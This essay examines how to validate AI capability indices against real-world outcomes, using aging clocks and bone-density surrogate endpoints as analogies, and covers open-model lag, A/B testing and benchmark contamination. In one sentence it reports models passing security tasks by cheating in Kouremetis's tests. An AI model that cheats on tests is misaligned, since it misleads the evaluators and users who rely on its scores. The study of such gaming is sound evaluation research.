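Death records could help settle whether the higher average GrimAge reading among Black participants reflects a real difference in risk. If Black and White participants of the same age and with the same reading die at the same rate, the difference is real. If the Black participants die less often, GrimAge reads too high for them.

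A clock that misestimates the difference between two groups can still predict outcomes within each group. Gibbs and colleagues report that age acceleration on first-generation clocks predicted death in more than 13,000 people from several ethnic groups. GrimAge2 gave higher readings for Black participants, but its association with death was consistent across groups.

### Shifted averages, changed slopes and lost associations

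These problems are easier to separate with a simple formula for the link between an index and an outcome:

outcome = a + b × index score

The researcher estimates a and b in one group and then checks whether they hold in another.

| What changes in the new group | Example from clocks | Invented example for an index |
|---|---|---|
| The average (a) | The Hannum clock reads over 20 years too high on a newer chip but still rises with age | Open models save less time than closed models with the same score |
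| The slope (b) | In one study, clocks had weaker links with health among Black Americans than among White Americans | Each index point saves a beginner one minute and an expert 12 seconds |
| The association disappears (b is near zero) | Horvath's clock showed no clear link with Alzheimer's in the admixed cohorts | The index predicts which models help English speakers but not which help Swahili speakers |

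A shifted average matters only for comparisons between groups, and subtracting a constant corrects it. For example, the newer chip lacks some of the sites the Hannum clock needs, so age acceleration calculated as clock age minus real age is wrong by more than 20 years. Fitting a line to people measured on that chip removes the error.

When the slope differs, the correction depends on the score, so each group needs its own regression line. If the index is no longer associated with the outcome in a group, it shouldn't be used to make decisions about that group.

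### Where the same score may mean different things

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when a given score means the same thing in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume this of language models. It notes that extra training on legal questions could raise a model's score on a test that includes them without making it more capable in general. Two models could then have the same score for different reasons.

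Distilled models are another likely case. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a small model can match its larger teacher's benchmark score but fail on different inputs, or answer when the teacher would have admitted uncertainty. *OpenThoughts* (2025) gives some evidence of such weaknesses. It tested distilled reasoning models on versions of a simple problem that all needed the same reasoning. The models did better on average than non-reasoning models, but their success rates differed greatly across versions. These models date from 2025, and uneven success rates alone don't show that an index overrates them. Showing that would require comparing distilled models with undistilled ones that have the same index score.

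A reasoning model's ECI depends on how much thinking it is allowed, so the main difficulty is knowing which settings a study used. *Frontier Lag* examined the full text of papers on reasoning models and reports that only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. A researcher who assigns such a model its highest published ECI score may therefore be matching the outcome to a setting that nobody in the study used.

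A model trained on much more English than Hindi may be less useful to a Hindi speaker than its score on English tests suggests. Translating the tests helps, but a translated question can be easier or harder than the original, so evaluators have to estimate its difficulty again.

Different groups of users and types of task also count as different populations. In Merali's trials, the benefit of AI depended on the type of office task, and the benefit of a better model depended on the translators' skill, so the slope relating model capability to outcome differed by skill level.

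Merali's two trials give a rough test of whether the relationship between training compute and task time transfers between occupations. Based on the translation trial alone, a tenfold increase in training compute would be expected to cut the time for office tasks by 12.3%. The office trial's estimate was about half that, but its 95% interval included both 12.3% and no effect. Even with over 800 participants between them, the two trials can't show whether the relationship transfers.

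### What the open-weight lag shows

There is more data on open models than on any other group. They appeal to companies that want to keep data on their own computers, and analysts usually express their lag behind closed models in months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate how far open models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the company's Progress Index, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 93 days, because a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached Kimi's level that much earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

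The lag in such a comparison depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed afterwards. Epoch AI's average lag since January, four months, is less sensitive to the date. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, or about 7 points on the ECI.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared open and closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171.

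*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two slightly older open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

If the best open models are about four months behind closed models in general but more than six months behind in cybersecurity, a general score probably overstates their cybersecurity ability relative to closed models. Neither lag alone would be evidence of bias, since open models may really be less capable. The evidence is still limited because the estimates cover different dates and models, and some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

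Mantell and Stewart also describe a test closer to real use, in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. The open models' results would be evidence against the index only if they did worse than closed models with similar index scores.

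A matched trial could test that directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 score about the same on the Progress Index, according to Raschka's figures. A researcher could randomly assign each worker one of the two models and compare the results. If workers did equally well with both, the score would mean much the same for these two models. A general conclusion would require testing several pairs from different developers.

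### Predicting one group from another

A study with more models can fit the relationship on one group and predict the other. Take an invented trial in which office tasks take 25 minutes without AI. Among the closed models, the fitted relationship is

minutes saved = 10 + 0.5 × (ECI − 150)

so an ECI point is worth half a minute. The researcher then uses this line to predict the time saved with four open models.

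| ECI of open model | Predicted minutes saved | Actual minutes saved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 152 | 11 | 5 | −6 |
| 156 | 13 | 8 | −5 |
| 160 | 15 | 12 | −3 |

On average, the open models save 4 minutes less than predicted. Since each ECI point corresponds to 0.5 minutes saved, their scores are 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 points too high for this use. An open model with a score of 156 saves about as much time as a closed model with a score of 148. Epoch AI's figure is 8 points per four months, so an open model that is four months behind on the index would be about eight months behind on this work.

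Before using this result, the researcher should run several checks, including comparing the open models' errors with those for closed models from a developer left out of the fit, because predictions are nearly always worse for models that weren't used in the fitting. If the closed models' errors average close to zero, the 4-minute shortfall is specific to the open models.

The researcher also needs to check the slope. Among these four open models it is 0.45 minutes per point, close enough to 0.5 that a constant correction is reasonable. If the slope were 0.2, the shortfall would grow with the score, and the researcher would need a separate line for open models.

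With four models, the average error is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −6.9 to −1.1 minutes, or an overestimate of between 2 and 14 points. Uncertainty in the slope adds to this. If a point were worth 0.25 minutes, the average error of 4 minutes would equal 16 points, and if it were worth 0.75, about 5. A study should therefore report the error in minutes as well as in points.

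The comparison also can't show whether open models score 8 points too high or closed models score 8 points too low. Someone choosing between an open and a closed model would make the same decision either way.

Finally, the cause may be something other than the model. Some companies that host open models run them slowly or with small errors, and the surrounding software may suit closed models better. A researcher who wants to validate the index should use the same software for every model and check the hosting. A buyer may prefer to test each model in the form they would use, because slow hosting would still waste their time.

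### Finding the benchmarks responsible

If the comparison shows a bias, the next task is to find its source. Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues did this for clocks by checking whether methylation at each site was associated with larger errors. They found such an association at 56 of the 353 sites in Horvath's clock.

They then looked for genetic variants that affect methylation at those sites, and found them for 42 of the 56. That is about what chance would produce, since 271 of the clock's 353 sites have such variants and a random selection of 56 would include about 43. The overlap is therefore not strong evidence that the variants cause the errors. The variants may still matter, because DunedinPACE, which did best at identifying Alzheimer's patients, has none at its 173 sites, but a comparison of a few clocks can't establish that they do.

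Educational testers similarly check exams for differential item functioning, which means that people from two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. To run this check on the ECI, a researcher would refit the index without one benchmark, then compare how open and closed models with the same score do on that benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies the idea to families of models, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether the statistical theory behind the ECI holds across languages.

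Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and closed models with an ECI of 150 score 50% on it, as the formula predicts. If open models with the same ECI average 60%, they match a closed model with an ECI of about 154. The benchmark is therefore about 4 ECI points easier for open models.

If all 41 benchmarks had similar influence on the index, one such benchmark would raise open models' scores by only about 4 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.1 points, while 20 with the same bias would raise them by about 2 points. As in the study of 174 diseases, the researcher also needs to correct for the number of tests.

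A flagged benchmark may measure a real strength or weakness, so removing it makes sense only if the index refitted without it predicts outcomes better for new models.

This method can also miss the most worrying kind of bias. If developers of open models tuned them equally to every benchmark, all their scores would rise together, and the index would overstate the models' capability without any one benchmark standing out. Only a comparison with outcomes outside the tests could reveal this.

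### Why a validated index goes out of date

Models and tests also change over time. Benchmarks become saturated, meaning that most new models score close to the maximum. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 adds 23 percentage points to its expected score, while raising it from 170 to 180 adds only about 3.

A benchmark can saturate quickly. Mantell and Stewart describe how this happened with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. The best models could barely win at the base difficulty at first, but half a year later they won more than nine games in ten. At the hardest difficulty the best model won only 20%, so games at that level could still separate the leading models.

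Index builders respond by adding harder tests, but these may measure different skills. For 2022 to 2024, SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on four benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. Many newer benchmarks involve long tasks with software tools. An index can put both kinds of test on one scale, but a link with outcomes found when the index relied on short questions may not hold once it relies on long tasks.

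Scores can also change when testers switch to a new harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools during a test. To measure the effect, testers can run the same models with the old and new harnesses. Suppose scores rise by 3 points on average, but by 5 for closed models and 1 for open ones. Subtracting 3 from every new score would leave the closed models 2 points too high and the open ones 2 points too low, so each group would need its own correction.

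The same applies to changes between versions of an index. Raschka avoided them by using the Progress Index instead of the better-known Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

#### Studies of outdated models

Outcome studies also take time, and the models they test may be old by the time the results appear. *Frontier Lag* examined 12,668 academic papers that test AI in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the ECI score of the best model in each paper with that of the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

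That figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Of the papers whose full text the audit examined, only 18.4% gave a test date. For the others, the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The two medians differ by about 7 points, which is what the best ECI score gains in six months at 14 points a year. Wrong dates could explain the whole difference if researchers who didn't state a date ran their tests about a year before publication, rather than the assumed six months. But researchers who report their dates may also be more careful and choose newer models, and then 10.45 could be about right for the papers without dates.

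Many papers also refer only to "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. When the audit instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

Even the smaller gap grows before publication. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a model that was 3.5 points behind it when tested will be about 10.5 points behind when the paper comes out six months later.

An older study can still give a good estimate of how an outcome changes with the index among the models it tested, but that estimate may not hold at much higher scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November. That is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the main models in Becker and colleagues' trial with software developers.

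The invented office trial shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Its fitted line predicts that a closed model scoring 174 would save 22 minutes on a 25-minute task, and that one scoring 180 would save all 25. People still need time to explain the task and check the result, so the real savings must level off before they reach 25 minutes. A trial in which no model scored above 160 would show little about the score at which that happens.

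### When to validate again

Repeating a full outcome study for every new model would cost too much. A smaller check is often enough, depending on what has changed.

| What changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The index has new benchmarks or weights | Score the same models with both versions, and refit the link with the outcome |
| The tester has changed the harness | Run some models from each group with both |
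| A new model scores more than 10 points above any in the outcome study | Test it in a small trial beside a model from the original study |
| Developers have started to train models in a new way | Compare new and older kinds of model with the same score |
| People in another occupation or language want to use the index | Run a small trial with them, using models with a wide range of scores |
| Outcomes for new models keep missing the predictions in the same direction | Repeat the full study |

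The 10-point limit is a judgement, not a statistical rule. At 14 points a year, it would require a new trial about every nine months.

Even a good index will sometimes predict badly, so evaluators also need a rule for when to respond to repeated misses. One option is to act when two new models in a row fall outside the 95% prediction range on the same side. If the errors were independent and the index still worked, this would happen for about one pair in 800 (2 × 0.025²). Two models from the same developer may share an error, so they should count as one.

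Including a few models from the original study in each new trial also helps explain any change. If an old model saves more time than before, the users or the software around it have probably changed. If it saves the same amount but new models save less than predicted, the link between the index and the outcome has probably changed. Open models are especially useful because researchers can keep a copy of the weights, while a closed model may no longer be available by the next trial.

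## Testing whether a gain on the index brings a gain in the outcome

An index can predict outcomes well but be a poor guide to whether a change in how developers build a model has helped. Grey hair predicts death, for example, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. A developer that uses an index to choose between training methods needs to know whether methods that raise the score also make the model more useful.

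Medical researchers face this problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements they use in place of an outcome to judge whether a treatment worked. Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022), in *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, explain why a good predictor may be a bad surrogate. A marker may predict who will fall ill and also change with treatment, but it is a surrogate only if the change treatments cause in the marker reliably predicts the change they cause in health. The paper describes a drug, MK-0773, that substantially increased lean body mass in people with muscle loss but had no effect on their leg strength or walking speed.

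### A drug that made bones denser but weaker

Relying on bone density to predict fractures led to a more harmful mistake. In the late 1980s, fluoride increased density more than any other osteoporosis drug, and eight European regulators approved it, according to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* (Erviti, Gorricho and colleagues, 2017). A randomised trial then found that women taking fluoride had denser spines but 3.2 times the rate of fractures outside the spine (95% interval 1.8 to 5.6). *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* notes that the trial had only 202 participants, but even the low end of that interval is a large harm. IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* explains that fluoride changes bone mineral, which makes bone denser and more brittle.

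The best-known formal test of a surrogate is Prentice's criterion. It requires that, among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment and those who didn't have the same chance of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Fluoride fails this test because a woman whose bones are dense from fluoride is more likely to break one than a woman with equally dense bones who never took it. A capability index would fail if two models had the same score but users did worse with one because its developer had trained it on questions like those in the benchmarks.

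### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make an outcome worse even if it improves a surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this surrogate paradox with invented numbers for a drug that controls irregular heartbeats. In the example, the drug affects survival only through its effect on the heartbeat.

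| | Patients who depend on a controlled heartbeat (30%) | Other patients (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat controlled without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Heartbeat controlled with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survive if it is controlled | 98% | 99% |
| Survive if it isn't | 0% | 98% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a controlled heartbeat from 31% to 93%. Survival would be 30 percentage points higher if everyone's heartbeat were controlled than if nobody's were. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%. Nearly all the patients whose heartbeat it controls would have survived anyway, while some patients who need a controlled heartbeat to survive lose that control on the drug.

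A model update could have the same effect if it fixed many mistakes that users would have caught and introduced a few that they wouldn't. The model's benchmark scores would rise but its users would do worse work, even if higher scores generally go with better work.

An average improvement can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case that meets Prentice's criterion, where the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate. The treatment raises the share of people with a good outcome by 3 percentage points but leaves 23.5% of people worse off.

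### Using each trial as one data point

Trial-level surrogacy is a more direct test. Researchers collect many trials, calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each one, and use a regression to check whether the first effect predicts the second. Each trial contributes one data point, however many people took part.

Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, tested this for bone density using 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they calculated how much more hip bone density changed with the drug than with the placebo, and how much the drug reduced fractures. After 24 months, the drugs' effect on density explained 73% of the variation in their effect on spinal fractures and 71% of the variation in their effect on all clinical fractures (those that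 come to a doctor's attention).

Those two figures come from only 14 and 15 trials because the others lacked the necessary measurements. The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 33% to 84%. Density measured after 12 months predicted fractures less well, explaining 59% and 46% of the variation.

The regression also gives a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict a benefit. Hip density had to rise 1.43 percentage points more than with placebo to predict fewer spinal fractures, and 2.04 points more to predict fewer clinical fractures overall. A new drug that raised density by 1 point more than placebo might still prevent fractures, but the density result alone wouldn't show it.

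None of the 22 trials tested fluoride. Most of the drugs slow bone breakdown and a few stimulate new growth, so the result shows that density is a good surrogate for drugs that work in those ways. This doesn't contradict the fluoride trial, because whether a measure is a good surrogate depends on the treatment as well as the measure.

On 19 December, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2025), qualified the percentage change in hip bone density over 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The qualification project took 12 years, even though doctors had used density scans since the 1980s and companies had already run the trials. According to IFP, the slowest part was getting data from the companies that held it.

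### How aging clocks responded in trials

Researchers have much less evidence of this kind for aging clocks. The best-known trial is CALERIE, which randomly assigned 220 healthy adults without obesity either to cut their calories by 25% for two years or to eat as usual. Waziry, Ryan and colleagues later measured three clocks in blood samples from 197 of them (*Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, 2023). The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Negative numbers mean slower or younger readings in the diet group.

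| Clock | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| DunedinPACE | −0.29 (−0.45 to −0.13) | −0.25 (−0.41 to −0.09) |
| PhenoAge | −0.03 (−0.19 to 0.12) | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.20) |
| GrimAge | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.07) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |

The effect on DunedinPACE is probably real. It was larger among people who cut their calories by more than 10%, and it barely changed when the researchers adjusted for white blood cells. It was also small, equal to a 2–3% slower pace of aging. (On average, the diet group cut their calories by only about 12%.)

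The three results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who ages 2–3% more slowly for two years gains two to three weeks. If the standard deviation of GrimAge's age acceleration is 4.5 years, the trial could only measure the effect on GrimAge to within about half a year, so it couldn't have detected a gain that small.

DunedinPACE predicts a sizeable fall in mortality from this treatment, while GrimAge predicts little or none. Waziry and colleagues note that, in observational studies, people whose pace of aging is 2–3% slower have a risk of death as much as 10–15% lower. At the hazard ratio of 1.10 per year given earlier for GrimAge, that difference in risk corresponds to a GrimAge reading 1.1 to 1.7 years younger. But the confidence interval at 24 months excludes any reduction in GrimAge of more than about 0.3 years. At least one of the clocks is therefore probably a poor surrogate for this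 treatment.

The trial can't show which, because follow-up ended when the diet did. The observational figure may also not apply, because a person with a slow reading in an observational study may have aged slowly for decades, while the trial participants ate less for two years.

Moqri and colleagues list a study of 18 people given young plasma in which GrimAge fell by 0.86 years and the other clocks didn't change, nearly the reverse of the CALERIE result. They also report that PhenoAge fell in CALERIE when calculated from ordinary blood tests, but not when calculated from methylation. A company that measured five clocks and reported only the one that improved could make many treatments look effective.

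Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, assembled 51 intervention studies and calculated the same 16 clocks for each. The review *Turning back time* lists reported reductions in newer clocks from exercise, a plant-rich diet, a statin, multivitamins and ketamine, among others. If clocks fell as much for treatments that don't improve health as for those that do, they would be bad surrogates. Testing this requires health outcomes from the same trials, and *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* describes research on what changes in clocks mean as still "in its infancy".

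No regulator appears to accept an aging clock as a surrogate endpoint. Moqri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that US regulators had approved no aging biomarker for any clinical use. IFP describes bone density as the only surrogate qualified through the FDA's biomarker programme, which means no clock has qualified. The FDA also accepts some surrogates case by case, so this doesn't completely rule out an exception.

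### Applying trial-level surrogacy to AI products

Software companies can run many more trials than drug companies. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) treats each change to an AI product, such as a new prompt, a new way of retrieving documents or a different model, as a trial. The company measures the change's effect on an offline test, which scores the system's answers to a fixed set of tasks, and its effect on users in a randomised live experiment (an A/B test). Schultzberg asks whether the first effect predicts the second well enough to skip the A/B test.

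Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion can't establish whether a gain on the test brings a gain for users. In one constructed case, every change meets the criterion, but a change's effect on the test gives no information about whether it helps or harms users. For example, longer answers might raise the test score, and the score might account for the whole effect on users, but users of one product might like long answers while users of another hate them. In a second case, each change has exactly the same effect on the test as on users, yet the criterion isn't met because the test measures each person's result with some noise. In practice, a company usually can't check the criterion, because the test scores a model's answers and the outcome describes what users do.

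#### Removing the noise from past results

Schultzberg's main example, which uses invented numbers, is a customer-support agent. The test measures the percentage of replies that resolve a customer's problem correctly. The outcome is the percentage of problems that stay resolved for a week without help from a human. The company has a log of 200 past changes, which records each change's effect on the test score and on the outcome.

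The true effects on the test vary between changes with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), and measurement noise adds a variance of 1. The reliability of the test effects is therefore 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09, and noise in the A/B tests adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the true test effects explain 60% of the variation in the true user effects, the company will observe

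0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that saw an R² of 0.24 might give up on a useful test. The company can correct the R² by subtracting the noise from the observed variances. It knows from its sample sizes that noise makes up 1 of the first variance, 5, and 0.09 of the second, 0.18. From the remaining 4 and 0.09, it can recover the true R² of 0.6. This is the same correction as the one for two noisy indices, applied to changes instead of levels.

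The correction fails if the two measurements share errors, for example because the company scored the same user sessions for both. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the errors had a correlation of 0.5 and the average estimate was 0.98 instead of 0.6.

#### Deciding which changes to release

The company then uses the log to predict the effect of a new change on users. In the example, if a change raises the test score by x percentage points, the predicted effect is

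0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The standard deviation of the true effect around this prediction is about 0.22 points. Suppose the company will release a change without an A/B test only if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%. The predicted effect must then be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.28 points, which requires a gain of 2.94 points on the test. By the same reasoning, the company can reject a change with a gain below −3.02 points, and it runs an A/B test on any change in between.

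Even with an R² of 0.6, the rule would let the company release only 14% of changes and reject 6%. The company would still have to test the other 80%. The table shows how these percentages vary with the true R² when the risk is held at 10%.

| True R² | Gain needed for release | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
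| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even a test with an R² of 0.9, much higher than the figure for bone density, would leave more than half the changes undecided. Most changes have small effects, and a small gain on the test could easily go with a small loss for users.

These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. If it estimates the relationship from a log of past changes, it will sometimes set the threshold too low. In simulations with a 5% target, the estimated threshold let through too many harmful changes for 20% of logs with 100 changes and 6% of logs with 400.

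Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was 0.023. The gain needed for release was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule would have required an A/B test for every headline.

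Noise doesn't explain this result, since the reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74. A clear headline may give readers less reason to click. Schultzberg knew that clarity and clicks were different, so the result is weak evidence about offline tests in general. It does show that someone using the rule can identify an uninformative test and avoid relying on it.

### Judges that favour one version

Many tests use a language model to grade answers. If the grader has the same error rates on the old and new versions, its errors only shrink the measured difference. For example, if it passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, a true improvement of 2 percentage points appears as (0.90 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.7 points, which is easy to correct by dividing by 0.85.

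Unequal mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose 63% of the old version's answers are good and 65% of the new version's are, but the judge dislikes the new version's style and passes only 87% of its good answers. The measured pass rates are

old: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%

new: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

The better version now looks 0.25 points worse. Adding more tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. To find such bias, people have to grade a sample of answers from both versions and compare the judge's error rates on each. Language models are known to favour their own writing, so an index that relies on one company's model as a judge could overrate that company's models.

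### Why unlike changes shouldn't be combined

Combining data on different kinds of change can create a relationship between test effects and outcome effects that doesn't exist within any one kind. In an example from Schultzberg, one kind of change lowers both the test score and the outcome by 3 units on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each kind, a change's effect on the test score doesn't predict its effect on the outcome. If the effects within each kind have a variance of 1, the combined data still have an R² of 0.81, but only because one kind of change is better than the other.

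In a more realistic simulation, the test predicted user effects well for prompt changes (R² of 0.72) but hardly at all for model swaps (R² of 0.02). Combining the two kinds of change gave an R² of 0.27. When the company applied the combined rule to model swaps, 10.6% of the swaps it released failed to help users, compared with a target of 5%.

Schultzberg calls validating benchmarks across very different models "the extreme case" of this problem. Even if an index predicts outcomes very well across models from 2023 to 2026, a 2-point gain from one more round of training may not help users. Adjusting for release date removes part of the problem, but models released in the same month can still differ in many ways that a single training change would not affect.

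### Why the rule needs random audits

Once a company starts to use the rule, it no longer measures how the changes it releases without an A/B test affect users. In the customer-support example, the company continues to run A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94, so it may not notice if large score gains stop helping users.

Schultzberg simulated developers who learn to raise the test score without improving the product. After the first six periods, test gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users. The company released about 19 of 150 proposed changes each period, and 31% of those released failed to help users, about three times the promised 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

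The solution is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise have released without a test. Testing 40% of these changes detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four periods. It also cut the number of harmful releases after the problem began from 59 to 23 per simulation. The sample has to be random because if staff tested only the changes that looked suspicious, the results wouldn't represent the rest.

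### Training to the benchmarks

The same problem could affect a whole-model index in two ways. One is contamination, where a model's training data contain benchmark questions, their answers or close paraphrases. The other is training to the test, where a developer gives the model extensive practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks. Such practice isn't always a problem, because it can teach useful skills. But either contamination or training to the test can raise a model's score by more than it improves the model's work for users.

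In the previous section's example, scoring 60% instead of 50% on a benchmark was worth about 4 ECI points. A developer that gained that much on every benchmark through practice alone would seem to have made about three and a half months of progress.

There is little evidence on how large the effect is. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for contamination with 100 multiple-choice questions. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed each question in full to another copy, which answered it. In the other condition, several copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only their combined versions. Several models scored higher on the damaged versions, some by much more than others, even though damaging a question shouldn't make it easier. Song and colleagues suggest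 that the fragments had triggered memories of benchmark material.

Memorisation could explain the result, but so could the rewording itself. The answering copy sees the question worded several ways, and some of the wordings may make it clearer. The researchers assumed that this benefit would be small. Running the same test on newly written questions, which no model could have memorised, would help separate the two explanations. The audit also covers only one benchmark and doesn't convert the effect into points on an index.

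Two results from earlier sections roughly indicate how large the effect could be. Ho and colleagues found a gap, equal to about 3 points on today's ECI scale, between benchmarks whose results developers publish and other benchmarks. The gap could be due to chance, but the comparison would also miss any tuning that helped equally on both sets. The extra security tasks that models passed by cheating in Kouremetis's tests would correspond to about 7 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. They would affect the whole index much less unless cheating were common on other benchmarks too.

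A developer could measure the effect directly by training copies of one model in different ways and testing each copy with randomly assigned users. The table compares the copies with the original model on office tasks, using invented results.

| Change to the model | Gain on the index | Extra minutes saved per task | Minutes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 8 points | 4.0 | 0.50 |
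| A longer thinking allowance | 4 points | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Practice on benchmark-like questions | 5 points | 0.2 | 0.04 |

In this example, the index is a reasonable surrogate for the first two changes but a bad one for practice on benchmark-like questions, just as bone density is a reasonable surrogate for most osteoporosis drugs but a bad one for fluoride. Averaging the three changes would hide this difference. Something similar happened in Merali's office trial, where better models got higher grades for their own work but didn't raise the grades of the people using them.

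### Whether new releases can serve as trials

Outsiders can't train copies of leading models, but they can study new releases, when both the index score and the outcome may change. A researcher could run a proper trial of an upgrade by randomly assigning people to the old or new version over the same period. METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 gave one data point of this kind. Comparing outcomes before and after a release would give much weaker evidence, because users' skills and the surrounding software may also have changed.

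A set of such trials would be more useful to buyers than to developers. Buyers replace one whole model with another, so they need to know whether differences in the index between models on sale predict differences in outcome. Developers want to know whether a particular training method helps, but a release usually combines more compute, new data, different training and better tools, so even a perfect trial of the upgrade wouldn't show which of these had helped.

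Measurement noise is also a greater problem for upgrades than for single models. If each ECI score has noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as for the July 2026 models discussed earlier, the difference between two scores has noise of about 2 points (1.4 × √2). If the true gains from upgrades vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured gains have a reliability of 9 ÷ (9 + 4) ≈ 0.69. With a reliability of 0.5 for the outcome, a true R² of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.21.

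Developers also choose which models to release partly by their benchmark scores, so the public record leaves out many versions that did badly. This can inflate the estimated R². In one of Schultzberg's examples, a log contained only changes with above-average test results. The selection left so little variation that subtracting the noise removed too much, and the estimated R² was 1 instead of 0.6. Researchers can correct for this if they know the selection rule, but companies rarely publish theirs.

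Finally, a researcher would need data from many upgrades. The intervals in the bone-density analysis were wide even with 14 or 15 trials and a strong relationship. Running fifteen randomised upgrade trials with several developers would be a major project, and small updates would have to be analysed separately from new generations of models. Companies that already run A/B tests when they change models could supply much of this evidence if they published the results, as drug companies eventually did for bone density.

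### When prediction is enough

Many people who use an index never try to change it, so they can reasonably say they don't need a surrogate. An insurer can use a clock to estimate how many customers will die without knowing whether lowering a reading would save anyone. Cummings and Kritchevsky point out that a marker that only predicts disease can help researchers recruit high-risk people for a trial. A forecaster estimating how much time AI will save office workers next year needs the relationship between the index and the outcome to stay the same, but has less need to know why it exists.

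The past relationship between index gains and time saved can be used to forecast savings as long as the reasons why scores rise stay roughly the same. Suppose a one-point gain saves half a minute when it comes from a real improvement and nothing when it comes from benchmark practice. If practice accounts for 10% of the gains, a 10-point rise will save 4.5 minutes. If developers come to depend on practice for half their gains, the same rise will save only 2.5 minutes, and a forecast based on the old relationship will be 80% too high.

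The more people rely on an index, the more reason developers have to influence their scores. A company whose sales depend on its ranking has a reason to train its models for the benchmarks. A company that faces stricter rules above a threshold may prefer a score just below it. So a forecaster can start with an index that predicts outcomes, even if raising the index wouldn't change them, but has to keep checking that the predictions hold.

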